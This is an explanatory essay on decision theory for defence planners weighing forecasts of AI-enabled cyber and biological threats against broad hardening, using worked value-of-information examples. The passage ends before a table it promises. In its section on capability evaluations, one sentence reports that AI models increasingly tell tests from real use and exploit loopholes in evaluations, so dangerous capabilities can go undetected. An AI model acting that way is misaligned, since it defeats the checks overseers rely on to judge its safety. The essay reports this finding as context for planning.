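# What better forecasts of AI threats are worth compared with broad hardening

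## What is a defence planner choosing between?

Advanced general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can help someone break into a computer network, and perhaps make a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, reports that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

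Most of the people who have to prepare for AI threats work outside AI development, running health ministries, national cyber agencies and hospital groups on fixed budgets. For example, around £1 billion of health-protection money backs the UK government's March 2026 pandemic strategy, according to the professional body IBMS (2026). Planners can spend such money on defences that help against many threats, on a defence against one particular threat, or on finding out which threat to expect.

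### What the money can buy

*Broad hardening* means defences that reduce harm from many threats at once. In cyber security it is largely routine maintenance. The *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in June, sets out a version of it. In the statement, the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) urge organisations to connect fewer systems to the outside world, install security updates faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, restrict who can log in to what, and rehearse their response to a break-in. Organisations can do all of this without knowing who the intruder will be. In biology, a good example is cleaning indoor air. Filters in a hospital ward remove airborne particles whether they carry influenza,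 a coronavirus or a pathogen from a laboratory.

Breadth is a matter of degree. Air filters, for example, do nothing against a disease spread by mosquitoes. In *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), the opening part of its pandemic strategy, the UK government lists five main routes of transmission (respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and living carriers such as mosquitoes). It says that some of the capabilities it needs work for all five routes, while others work only for particular ones. So even a planner who wants broad defences has to guess to some extent which threats are coming.

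A *tailored defence* is strong against one particular threat and of little use otherwise. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes a case from Poland, where the national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, used the company's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. MikroTik issued fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. OpenAI is describing its own product, so it may overstate how much the AI contributed. The fixes are a tailored defence because they close six flaws in one maker's equipment.

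In biology, a stock of anthrax vaccine is an example of a tailored defence. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021), which proposes an early-warning system, objects that most of the small sum spent on biosecurity goes on anthrax and similar agents, although the worst pandemics could kill orders of magnitude more people. It also warns that a sophisticated attacker would design a pathogen without the genetic sequences that existing tests look for. Any tailored defence against an intelligent opponent faces this difficulty. The lists of named agents on which biodefence has long centred have the same weakness, and *Computational and Systems Biology Advances to Enable Bioagent-Agnostic Signatures* (2023) argues for supplementing them with markers of what an infection does to the body, which can be detected without prior knowledge of the agent.

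The remaining option is *better information*, most of which protects nobody until someone acts on it. For example, the UK Health Security Agency's first health security risk assessment ranked respiratory infections with pandemic potential highest (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *First health security risk assessment highlights risk of respiratory pandemic and AMR*, 2026). In the US, Executive Order 14409 directs two agencies to measure the cyber capabilities of leading AI models in classified settings, and asks developers to hand over such models up to 30 days before release, according to *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, a commentary in The Cipher Brief.

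### Forecasts, evaluations and threat intelligence

Information about AI threats comes in three main kinds, and they answer different questions.

A *capability forecast* is a dated, probabilistic prediction of what AI systems will be able to do. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, some model that anyone can download will be able to break into a typical hospital network without human help. The Five Eyes leaders came close to a forecast when they wrote of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) that "The timeline is not years, it is months." But they gave no probability or testable event, so a planner can learn little from the statement except that the matter is urgent. Even a proper forecast can be wrong, and if it is right, the planner still doesn't know whether anyone wants to attack a hospital.

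A *capability evaluation* is a test of what an existing AI model can do, often with its safeguards (the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests) switched off. Testers might ask the model to find flaws in a piece of software or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, then score the results. The classified measurements under the executive order are evaluations. Their great advantage is that they test a real system, but they provide no direct evidence about next year's models or about attackers. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

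*Threat intelligence* is information about who is attacking or preparing to attack, with what tools and against which targets. CERT Polska had some when it saw attacks on MikroTik routers. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) gives another example, reporting that intruders used AI in recent break-ins to American and Canadian systems. Intelligence covers the people behind attacks, but mainly those who have already begun to act. An attack that will become possible only with next year's model has left no traces yet. This limit matters more in biology than in cyber security, because deliberate biological attacks are rare, while break-ins to computer networks happen daily. The UK Health Security Agency gave "repeated historical precedence" as one reason for its ranking of respiratory infections, but an engineered pathogen has no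 such history.

### From a capability to a threat

A capability becomes a threat only in combination with an actor who would use it to do harm, access to the model, and an exposed target. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, lay out the steps as a causal chain:

1. Development: someone builds an AI system with the capability.
2. Diffusion: the system becomes available to various users.
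3. Use: somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm.
4. Initial harm: the use leads to a first harmful event.
5. Impact: further losses follow from that event.

They illustrate the chain with spear phishing, which means sending deceptive messages written for a particular victim. A criminal uses a general-purpose model to write the messages, and an employee of an arms manufacturer falls for one. The criminal then gets into the company's files and sells them to a foreign state, which uses them to copy a weapon or learn its weak points. Defenders can break the chain after the model has spread. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, install a tool that warns of suspicious emails, or plant false documents so that the stolen files mislead the buyer. The chain also covers accidents.

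Bernardi and colleagues also place sources of information along the chain. Predictions of likely capabilities come before development, and evaluations come before release. Threat intelligence overlaps with what they call usage and incident information, which arrives once people have access to the system. A planner who has only an evaluation therefore knows something about the early part of the chain and has to guess at the rest.

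*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) shows how much guessing this can involve. It examined published claims about the dangers of openly released models, checking, among other things, whether each work identified a clear threat, estimated the risk that existed without such models, considered the defences already in place, and assessed how easily society could add new ones. It found that a 2023 paper by Gopal and colleagues, on the danger that untrained people could obtain and create pandemic pathogens, identified the threat clearly but did not analyse how a lone attacker would fare without AI. The 2023 paper also left controls on buying raw materials out of its brief look at existing defences, and gave no evidence that its proposed remedies, legal liability and insurance, would work. The threat may still be real, but a health ministry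 could not tell from the paper how much to spend, or on what.

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose assessing the country as well as the AI model. They borrow the term "context gap" for the shortage of evaluations that cover a model's surroundings. For cyber attacks, they would use measures such as national reliance on digital services and how widely organisations install patches; for biological attacks, stocks of medicines and the number of specialists. When they tried the method on Australia, they found weak points, including its stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies. They could not easily say whether Australia was resilient enough, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough. Still, a country can probably learn its own weak points more easily than an attacker's plans, and knowledge of its weak points stays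 useful whoever the attacker is.

### Defending against AI that has already spread

If developers could keep every dangerous capability out of the wrong hands, the planner would have much less to choose between. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that they can. First, training costs are falling, so more and smaller developers can build capable models, and a regulator cannot easily monitor them all. By one estimate, OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 needed. Second, some developers release models without safeguards, small teams can remove safeguards cheaply, and models leak, as Meta's Llama did one week after the company offered it to researchers. Third, restrictions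 also hinder legitimate users. Removing a model's knowledge of virology, for example, affects medical students as well as bioterrorists.

So, alongside limits on developers, they urge *adaptation*, which means changing other parts of society so that a given AI capability does less harm once it has spread to a given extent. Climate policy has the same division between cutting emissions and building flood defences. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion essay, adds the example of cars. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, partly because of seat belts, crumple zones, speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving. The comparison makes adapting to AI look somewhat easier than it is, because cars took most of a century to spread, and the essay acknowledges that the pace of AI is a problem of its own.

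Developments since 2024 have mostly strengthened the argument. The clearest examples involve *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run them and strip out their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, and nobody can recall a model's parameters after release. In September, NSA (2026), with the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA, warned that AI companies based in China were "distilling" American frontier models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. The limits an American developer places on its model do not bind a company that trains a copy.

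If a capability that is behind a company's safeguards today may be free to download in about a year, the planner has about that long to buy defences. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of open-weight models, likewise describes the present as a narrow window in which societies can prepare deliberately while the threats are still comparatively limited.

Bernardi and colleagues worry that readers will take their argument for adaptation as a reason to relax limits on developers, and they say plainly that it is not one. The adaptation cycle they recommend begins with identifying, forecasting and assessing risks, then moves to choosing and implementing a response, so their argument does not simply favour hardening either. Their example is a pair of US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding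 software flaws. In that case, a forecast prompted a fairly broad defence. A planner who accepts the case for adaptation has reason to prepare urgently but must still decide how to divide the budget between forecasting and hardening.

### Two opposing intuitions

Many people think the division is obvious, and they disagree about which way it goes.

Some argue that money spent without knowing the threat is mostly wasted, because no budget covers everything that might go wrong and a little protection against each possibility may be no protection against the one that happens. Bengio and colleagues partly support this view. They write that it is difficult to design targeted measures without a clear understanding of which risks are most likely or most consequential, and that there is little concrete evidence that most resilience measures work against harms from AI. Supporters of this view can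 also point to Covid-19. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into the UK's handling of the pandemic, said that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", having planned mainly for influenza (Ireland, 2024, *UK Government 'failed citizens' with lack of preparation for COVID-19 pandemic*). Yet the inquiry also found that coronaviruses in Asia and the Middle East had made such an outbreak foreseeable, according to Independent Nurse's *Government failed the public with fatal strategic flaws in pandemic plans*. On this reading, better use of the information would have directed the money to the right disease.

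Others think forecasts are too poor to plan on and would put the money into measures that help in every case. Sam Ghebrehewet and Ting Shi argue in a journal editorial, summarised by the University of Edinburgh's Usher Institute in *Sustained investment in pandemic preparedness essential for global health security* (2026), that the challenge is to keep health systems flexible rather than to identify the next pathogen. The UK government now takes a similar view. It calls a future pandemic a certainty, says it does not know what will cause it, and wants equipment, people and infrastructure that can adapt to different pathogens. In cyber security, the view suits small states. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a doctrine drawn from Estonia's experience, starts from the premise that most nations face more attacks than they can handle. It recommends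 raising the security baseline everywhere, deciding in advance which functions of the state must not fail, and aiming to make incidents "non-decisive". Supporters of this view can also point to Covid-19, because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* faulted the government's 2011 pandemic strategy for being too inflexible to adapt.

Covid-19 is weaker evidence than it looks for either better forecasts or broad hardening. Thomas House, a statistician at the University of Manchester, told the Science Media Centre that the claim that Britain prepared for flu and not Covid "makes little sense to me". Another scientist quoted there thought the 2011 plans were as unfit for flu as for other viruses, because they ignored the possibility of holding back the wave of infection until vaccines were ready. If that is right, a correct forecast of a coronavirus would have helped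 only by leading someone to rewrite the plans.

Likewise, a forecast of AI threats is useful only if it could change what a planner buys. A hospital group that would buy the same updates and backups whichever attacker a forecast named gains nothing from the forecast, however accurate it is. Even a rough forecast may help a ministry a good deal if it must choose which of two vaccines to stockpile. Both sides tend to argue about how accurate forecasts are, but accuracy cannot settle the matter until someone has also listed the purchases a forecast might change.

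## How is the worth of a forecast worked out?

*Value-of-information analysis*, a part of decision theory, calculates what a piece of information is worth to someone facing a particular choice. Here it starts with a list of the purchases that a forecast might change. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out the mathematics for business problems in which a manager can run a test before deciding, for example, whether to accept a batch of purchased parts. Ronald Howard's paper *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* links Howard's work with a definition of the value of information as a buying price, the most that the decision-maker should pay for it.

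The definitions are equivalent for a planner who measures losses in money and wants the lowest average loss. The planner can choose a defence now, or wait and choose after seeing the information. Each option has an *expected loss*, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities. The information is worth the difference between the two expected losses.

Governments have faced choices of this kind before. In *A Value for Information*, a paper on strategic weapons that the CIA released in 1996, Oldham asked whether the United States gained more from knowing the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles or the exact number of Soviet interceptors. The answer matters to anyone deciding which intelligence systems to buy.

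### The two-threat example

This example uses made-up numbers. A planner knows that exactly one of two threats will come, say pathogen A or pathogen B, and gives A a 60% chance and B 40%. The planner can buy a vaccine against A, a vaccine against B, or clean indoor air, which is the broad hardening in this example. All three cost the same, and the budget covers only one. With no defence, the country loses 100 units, where a unit might stand for £1 million. A vaccine cuts the loss to 10 if it matches the pathogen and does nothing if it doesn't. Clean air cuts the loss to 40 either way.

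| Choice | Loss if A comes (60%) | Loss if B comes (40%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Defence tailored to A | 10 | 100 | 46 |
| Defence tailored to B | 100 | 10 | 64 |
| Broad hardening | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The defence tailored to A has an expected loss of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46. Hardening has a lower expected loss, 40, even though A is the more likely threat and the tailored defence is by far the strongest against it.

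If a threat has probability p, the defence tailored to it has an expected loss of 10p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 90p. Tailoring makes sense only if this is below 40, which requires p to be more than two thirds, the planner's *decision threshold*. Information helps this planner only if it can raise the probability of one threat above two thirds.

### What certainty would be worth

Lecture notes for the University of Illinois' *ECE 307* course compare a source of perfect information to a clairvoyant, an expert whose forecasts always come true. A planner who could ask a clairvoyant would buy the right vaccine for whichever threat came and lose 10. Without the clairvoyant, the planner hardens and loses 40, so the value of perfect information is 30.

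In general, write p(s) for the probability of threat s, and L(a, s) for the loss when the planner has chosen defence a and threat s comes. Then:

Value of perfect information = minₐ Σₛ p(s) L(a, s) − Σₛ p(s) minₐ L(a, s)

The symbol minₐ means "pick the defence with the lowest loss", and Σₛ means "add up over the threats". Both terms use these operations, but in a different order. In the first, the planner must pick one defence before knowing the threat, so its loss is averaged over all the threats. In the second, the planner learns the threat first and picks the best defence for it.

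Raiffa and Schlaifer reach the same figure through what they call *opportunity loss*, the amount by which a choice turns out worse than the best choice in hindsight. A planner who hardens loses 40 where the right vaccine would have lost 10, so the opportunity loss is 30 whether A or B comes, and the average is 30. They point out that nobody should spend more on a test than the expected opportunity loss of deciding without it. This planner can therefore turn down a forecasting programme that costs 35 without asking how accurate it is.

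### A forecast that is sometimes wrong

Suppose that a team forecasts which of two threats, A or B, will occur, and is right 80% of the time whichever threat is coming. The planner needs to know how probable A is once the team has forecast A, which may not be 80%. *Bayes' rule* gives the answer by combining the team's accuracy with the probability the planner gave A before the forecast.

It is easiest to follow with 100 imaginary cases. A comes in 60 of them, and the team correctly forecasts A in 48 of those. B comes in the other 40, and the team wrongly forecasts A in 8 of those. So the team forecasts A in 56 cases altogether and is right in 48 of them, which is 86%. By the same reasoning, the team forecasts B in 44 cases and is right in 32, which is 73%. The same team is less trustworthy when it forecasts B, because B was the less likely threat to begin with. As a formula:

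Probability of A after a forecast of A = (starting probability of A × chance of that forecast if A is coming) ÷ (overall chance of that forecast)

Here that is 0.6 × 0.8 ÷ 0.56 = 0.86.

Both 86% and 73% are above two thirds, so the planner should buy whichever vaccine the forecast points to. The vaccine matches the threat in 80 cases out of 100 and fails in 20, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28. That is 12 less than hardening, so the forecast is worth 12. With x standing for the forecast that the planner receives, the general formula is:

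Value of imperfect information = minₐ Σₛ p(s) L(a, s) − Σₓ p(x) minₐ Σₛ p(s | x) L(a, s)

Here p(s | x) is the probability of threat s after forecast x, given by Bayes' rule. Before paying for the forecast, the planner works out what each possible forecast would lead to and averages over them. The next table shows the results for teams of different accuracy.

| Accuracy | Probability of A after a forecast of A | Probability of B after a forecast of B | Best response | Expected loss | Value of the forecast |
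|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 65% | 45% | Harden either way | 40 | 0 |
| 60% | 69% | 50% | Tailor to A, or harden if the forecast is B | 38.8 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 78% | 61% | Tailor to A, or harden if the forecast is B | 34.6 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 86% | 73% | Tailor to whichever threat the team forecasts | 28 | 12 |
| 90% | 93% | 86% | Tailor to whichever threat the team forecasts | 19 | 21 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | Tailor to whichever threat the team forecasts | 10 | 30 |

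A forecast starts to have value at an accuracy of four sevenths, or about 57%, the point at which a forecast of A raises the probability of A to two thirds. A forecast of B starts to have value only at 75%.

### Information that changes nothing

The 55% forecast is informative, since a forecast of A should raise the planner's probability of A from 60% to 65%. But hardening is still the best choice at 65%, so the planner buys what they would have bought anyway and loses just as much. Raiffa and Schlaifer assign a value of zero to any result that doesn't change the original choice, however much it shifts the probabilities.

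The same goes for information about things other than the threat. Suppose the planner isn't sure how well clean air works, and the loss with hardening is equally likely to be 35 or 45. A study could settle this, but the planner would harden whatever it found, because even 45 is less than the 46 expected from the next best choice, the defence tailored to A. If the two possibilities were 30 and 50, the study would be worth something, because the planner would switch to the tailored defence on learning that the figure was 50, and the expected loss would fall from 40 to 38.

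*Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020) is a guide for people who decide which medical treatments and trials to fund. It warns that the most uncertain quantities are not necessarily the ones most worth studying. A treatment's costs and benefits can be very uncertain, but if every plausible value leads to the same decision, the decision itself is not uncertain.

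### Why the first improvements may be worth nothing

The table shows that extra accuracy is worth more when a forecast is already accurate, whereas with most goods the first units are worth the most. Moving from a coin toss to 57% accuracy gains the planner nothing. Each extra percentage point is worth 0.42 between 57% and 75%, and 0.90 above 75%.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a general result of this kind in 1984. According to *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, they showed that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. Free information never makes a decision-maker of this kind worse off, so unless the information is useless, its value must rise at an increasing rate over some range. In the two-threat example, the value follows straight lines that bend upwards wherever a forecast begins to change the choice. This shape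 also matches a result in *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions*.

The result has exceptions, and Radner and Stiglitz gave examples in which the first bit of information is the most valuable. In the two-threat example, the value of a forecast is flat at first because the planner starts with a clear preference for hardening. If the probability of A had been exactly two thirds, hardening and tailoring to A would have been equally good choices, and a forecast only slightly better than a coin toss would have had some value.

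Whether returns diminish also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, and that another almost never does. Percentage points of accuracy are only one possible measure, and what a planner spends is money and staff time. If the first seven points take almost no money or staff time to achieve, the flat stretch does no harm. It does harm when a funder halves a forecasting programme's budget, expecting to keep half the benefit, and accuracy drops from 65% to 55%, which is within the flat stretch.

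Weak forecasts can also be worth more together than apart. Suppose two teams are each right 55% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Either team's forecast alone is worth nothing to the planner. But when both forecast A, the probability of A rises to 69%, which is enough to justify tailoring, and the pair is worth about 0.6. Fenwick and colleagues advise analysts to value related pieces of evidence as a group, partly because the separate values usually don't add up to the joint one. The gain depends on the independence, so two teams that read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes are worth no more than one.

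### Does more uncertainty make information more valuable?

Information seems worth more to someone who knows less. Fenwick and colleagues illustrate this with bags of money. If one of two bags contains $100 and the other nothing, choosing blind wins $50 on average and knowing which is which wins $100, so perfect information is worth $50. If only one of five bags contains the $100, choosing blind wins $20 on average, so perfect information is worth $80.

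The pattern does not always hold. Hilton (1981), in *The Determinants of Information Value*, found that some features of an information source have a consistent effect on its value, while features of the decision and the decision-maker do not. The planner's initial uncertainty is a feature of the decision, and the two-threat example shows how it can have the opposite effect. The next table keeps the forecast at 70% accuracy and varies the starting probability of A.

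| Starting probability of A | Best choice without a forecast | Value of a 70% accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Harden | 3.0 |
| 60% | Harden | 5.4 |
| 67% (two thirds) | Harden or tailor to A (a tie) | 8.0 |
| 80% | Tailor to A | 1.2 |
| 90% | Tailor to A | 0 |

The planner is most uncertain when the chance of A is 50%, but the forecast is worth more at 60% and more still at two thirds. At 50%, hardening is so far ahead of both vaccines that a moderately good forecast is only just enough to change the planner's choice. At 90%, the planner is so confident of A that even a forecast of B leaves the chance of A above two thirds, so the choice stays the same. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* shows that, under quite general conditions, information is worth most when the decision-maker is indifferent between the options beforehand, and less the more strongly they prefer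 one of them. A planner who is torn between two defences should therefore expect to gain more from a forecast than one who is less sure which threat is coming but clearly prefers one defence.

Attitudes to risk have no consistent effect either. A planner who follows the 80% accurate forecast loses 28 on average, but one time in five has the wrong vaccine and loses 100. A planner who hardens never loses more than 40. Some planners would accept a higher average loss to avoid the worst case, which amounts to counting a loss of 100 as a larger one, say 160. For a planner who starts at 60% for A, this reduces the value of the 70% accurate forecast from 5.4 to nothing, because acting on it now looks too dangerous. For a planner who starts at 80%, it raises the value from 1.2 to 9.6, because that planner was already going to tailor to A and the forecast helps them avoid doing so when it would be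 a disaster.

### Comparing the value with the cost of a study

Health economists have turned the method into a procedure for deciding whether to pay for another clinical trial. Fenwick and colleagues give an example with three treatments, X, Y and Z, and five equally likely possibilities for how well they work. The average benefits are 11, 13 and 12 units per patient, where one unit is equivalent to a year of life in full health, so a doctor choosing on present evidence should use Y. But Y is the best treatment in only two of the five cases. If doctors knew which case was true and chose accordingly, the average benefit would be 15, so perfect information is worth 2 units per patient.

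They then multiply by the number of patients the decision affects. With 100 patients a year for five years, and a discount for benefits that arrive later, perfect information is worth 943 units of health. At $50,000 a unit, that is about $47 million, and a trial that costs more than this cannot be worth doing. A trial that costs less may be worth doing, so the analyst then estimates the value of that particular trial.

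To see how this second step works, suppose someone may look into three of the five bags before choosing. There is a 60% chance the money is in one of those three. If it isn't, the person guesses between the remaining two. The expected winnings rise from $20 to $80, so looking is worth $60. If it costs $10 to look at all and $5 for each bag, three bags cost $25, and the net gain is $35. Analysts compare trials in the same way and choose the design with the largest net gain. *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* does this for 24 possible trials of an online programme that helps people keep weight off.

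The two-threat planner can make the same calculation. If a unit is worth £1 million and a forecasting programme costs £5 million, the programme has a net gain of £7 million at 80% accuracy and £0.4 million at 70%, and a net loss of £3.8 million at 60%. A net gain shows only that the programme is better than having no forecast, because the same £5 million could have been spent on more hardening.

Two concerns from health economics also apply to threat forecasts. The first is how many people can use the result. A 60% accurate forecast that costs £5 million isn't worth buying for a single planner, who gains £1.2 million from it. If five planners face the same choice and share the forecast, they gain £6 million between them, which is more than it cost. It may therefore be worthwhile for a government to pay for a forecast that many organisations can use, even when it isn't worth the price to any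 one hospital.

The worth of a forecast also depends on how long the result stays useful. Fenwick and colleagues note that published studies tend to assume one year, or ten to twenty, without a clear justification, and that the answer can be very sensitive to this choice. A forecast of which AI threat will come first may be out of date well before ten years have passed. Waiting for a study also causes losses. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, an analysis of a possible surgical trial, subtracts these losses as well as the money spent.

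Even in medicine, the method is more common in journals than in actual decisions. Fenwick and colleagues attribute this partly to its reputation as complex and hard to interpret, and partly to a shortage of people who can do the analysis.

### What the method needs, and where it strains

The planner has to supply a list of options, a probability for each threat, and a loss for each combination of option and threat, because the mathematics doesn't provide them. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe the first step as "a purely intuitive selection" of the options that deserve a closer look, and say it would be hopeless to search for the best of all possible courses of action. They also need every loss in a common unit, so that the planner can subtract the cost of the test from the benefit. In their example, the director of a clinic might measure both in patients cured, and convert a new drug's side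 effects into the improvement in the cure rate that would make up for them. A planner who weighs deaths against stolen data has a harder conversion to make.

Leaving a threat off the list can make a forecast seem much more valuable than it is. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a third threat, C, which the planner hasn't thought of. Neither vaccine works against it, while clean air still limits the loss to 40. A planner who follows the 80% accurate forecast now loses 28 nine times out of ten and 100 the tenth time, an average of 35.2. The forecast is worth 4.8, but the planner thought it was worth 12. If the chance of C were more than one in six, the planner would do better to ignore the forecast and harden.

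This assumes that clean air works against C. If C is a disease spread by mosquitoes, clean air doesn't work against it, and the forecast is still worth 10.8. Fenwick and colleagues concede that no analysis can include "unknown unknowns", and suggest that analysts be more creative about what they put into the model.

It is also hard to assign probabilities to events that have never happened, and a planner may feel that any figure for an engineered pandemic is made up. Fenwick and colleagues advise against leaving a quantity out for lack of evidence, because that treats it as if it were known exactly. They recommend using a wide range instead, and asking experts to estimate the range where there are no data.

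Sometimes the planner needs only a range for the starting probability of A. The 80% accurate forecast is worth 12 for any starting probability between one third and two thirds, because in that range the planner would harden without the forecast and follow the forecast if they had it. Two officials who put the chance of A at 40% and 60% can therefore still agree on what to pay for the forecast. The method works less well against an intelligent attacker, who may change plans on seeing the defence, because the probabilities then depend on what the planner buys.

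The value is much more sensitive to the forecast's accuracy, which a planner can judge only from a record of past forecasts. Suppose a team got 14 of 20 comparable forecasts right. That suggests an accuracy of 70%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 86%. Over that range, the forecast could be worth anywhere from nothing to about 17.

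## When does a better forecast beat the same money spent on hardening?

The two-threat planner could spend the £5 million on stronger hardening instead of a forecast. Suppose it would buy better air filters, which cut the loss with hardening from 40 to 30 whichever pathogen comes, a gain of 10. The forecast that is right 80% of the time gains 12, so it is slightly better. At 70% accuracy the forecast gains only 5.4, and the filters are clearly better. The two are equally good at an accuracy of about 78%. A planner would need a record of more than a hundred comparable forecasts to tell a team that is right 78% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time with the usual statistical confidence.

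### When hardening makes a forecast less useful

With £10 million the planner could buy both the forecast and the hardening, but the forecast would then be worth less than it was alone. Once hardening holds the loss to 30, a vaccine is the better choice only if its pathogen has a probability above seven ninths (78%), up from two thirds. A forecast of A still justifies the vaccine because it raises the probability of A to 86%, but a forecast of B raises the probability of B to only 73%. So the planner buys the vaccine against A in 56 cases out of 100, hardens in the other 44, and loses 26 on average, which is 4 less than without the forecast.

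The same thing happens if the planner buys the forecast first. It cuts the loss from 40 to 28, and the filters then cut it by only 2 more. Economists call two goods *substitutes* when having one makes the other less valuable. If each costs £5 million and a unit of loss is £1 million, the planner should buy only one, since the second would save less than it costs.

| Loss with hardening | Accuracy at which a forecast starts to have value | Value of an 80% accurate forecast | Value of perfect information |
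|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 57% | 12 | 30 |
| 35 | 63% | 7 | 25 |
| 30 | 70% | 4 | 20 |
| 25 | 77% | 1.2 | 15 |
| 20 | 84% | 0 | 10 |

If broad hardening holds the loss to 20, the 80% forecast adds nothing, because the vaccine has an expected loss of about 23 even after a forecast of A. Perfect information would still be worth 10, so a well-hardened country can gain from forecasts, but only from ones much more accurate than 80%.

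Suppose the planner splits the £5 million equally, so that half buys a forecast that is right 65% of the time and the other half reduces the expected loss with hardening from 40 to 35. The planner's expected loss is then about 34, which is worse than spending everything on the forecast (28) or everything on hardening (30). The weaker forecast still leads the planner to choose the vaccine against A in 53 cases out of 100, but the expected loss in those cases is about 34, barely better than the 35 from hardening.

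### When hardening makes a forecast more useful

Some hardening works best when the planner knows where to put it. Suppose A is an attack on a hospital group's remote-login software, B is an attack on its patient records, and nobody sells a tailored defence against either. General hardening limits the loss to 40. A forecast on its own is worthless, because the group has nothing to choose between. Now suppose the group can hire a repair team that has time to work on only one system before the attack. The loss falls to 15 if the team picks the right system and stays at 40 if it picks the wrong one.

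Without a forecast, the group sends the team to the remote-login software, the more likely target, and the expected loss is 25. With the 80% forecast, it sends the team to the predicted target, and the expected loss falls to 20. The forecast was worth nothing before the group had a repair team and is worth 5 now, so the forecast and the team are *complements*. Predictions of which software flaws attackers will use are useful in the same way, because few organisations can fix every flaw at once. The next section examines the record of these predictions.

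So the effect depends on the kind of hardening. Filters that work equally well against both pathogens shrink the difference between a good choice and a bad one, so the forecast is worth less. A repair team that can go to either system gives the planner a new choice, which a forecast can inform. Many real measures combine the two. Installing updates everywhere is general hardening, but somebody has to decide which machines get them first.

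Information can also make an organisation more willing to invest in hardening. In a 2015 article, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and two co-authors argue that firms are less prone to delay important security investments when they share information with each other, according to the University of Maryland School of Public Policy. They treat a security investment as an option, something a firm can buy now or later. Uncertainty is a reason to wait, so information that reduces it weakens the case for waiting. The argument is theoretical, though the US Securities and Exchange Commission cited it when justifying a rule on disclosing cyber risks.

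### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters have studied a simpler choice that their users face repeatedly: whether to pay for protection against an event that may not come. The *cost-loss model* of this choice dates from the early twentieth century. Allan Murphy used it to work out what forecasts are worth. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) calls him a pioneer in checking probabilistic weather forecasts.

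Protection costs C, and an unprotected user loses L if the event happens. When the probability of the event is p, an unprotected user loses pL on average, so the user should protect whenever p is greater than C divided by L, the *cost-loss ratio*. If protection costs a tenth of the possible loss, it is worth buying at any probability above 10%.

The two-thirds threshold in the two-threat example is the same kind of ratio. A planner who switches from hardening to a vaccine loses an extra 60 if it is the wrong vaccine and saves 30 if it is the right one, and 60 / (60 + 30) is two thirds.

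Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives a measure of how much a forecast helps a given user. Write o for the *base rate*, the share of occasions on which the event happens. The *hit rate* H is the share of events that the forecast catches, and the *false-alarm rate* F is the share of quiet occasions on which it gives an alarm anyway. The average expense per occasion is then:

- Without a forecast: C or oL, whichever is smaller (always protect, or never protect)
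- With a perfect forecast: oC (protect only when the event is coming)
- With a real forecast: HoC + F(1 − o)C + (1 − H)oL (pay for hits and false alarms, and lose L on each miss)

*Relative economic value* is the saving from the real forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect one:

Relative value = (expense without a forecast − expense with the real forecast) ÷ (expense without a forecast − expense with a perfect forecast)

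Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a hospital group suffers an attack in 20 months out of every 100, at £1 million an attack, and can prevent an attack by cutting its network off from the outside for the month. A warning service gives an alarm in 80% of the months with an attack and in 10% of the others. If a month's disconnection costs £200,000, then over 100 months the group disconnects 24 times (16 hits and 8 false alarms), which costs £4.8 million, and loses £4 million to the four attacks the service misses. The total is £8.8 million, or £88,000 a month. The next table repeats the calculation for other costs of disconnecting.

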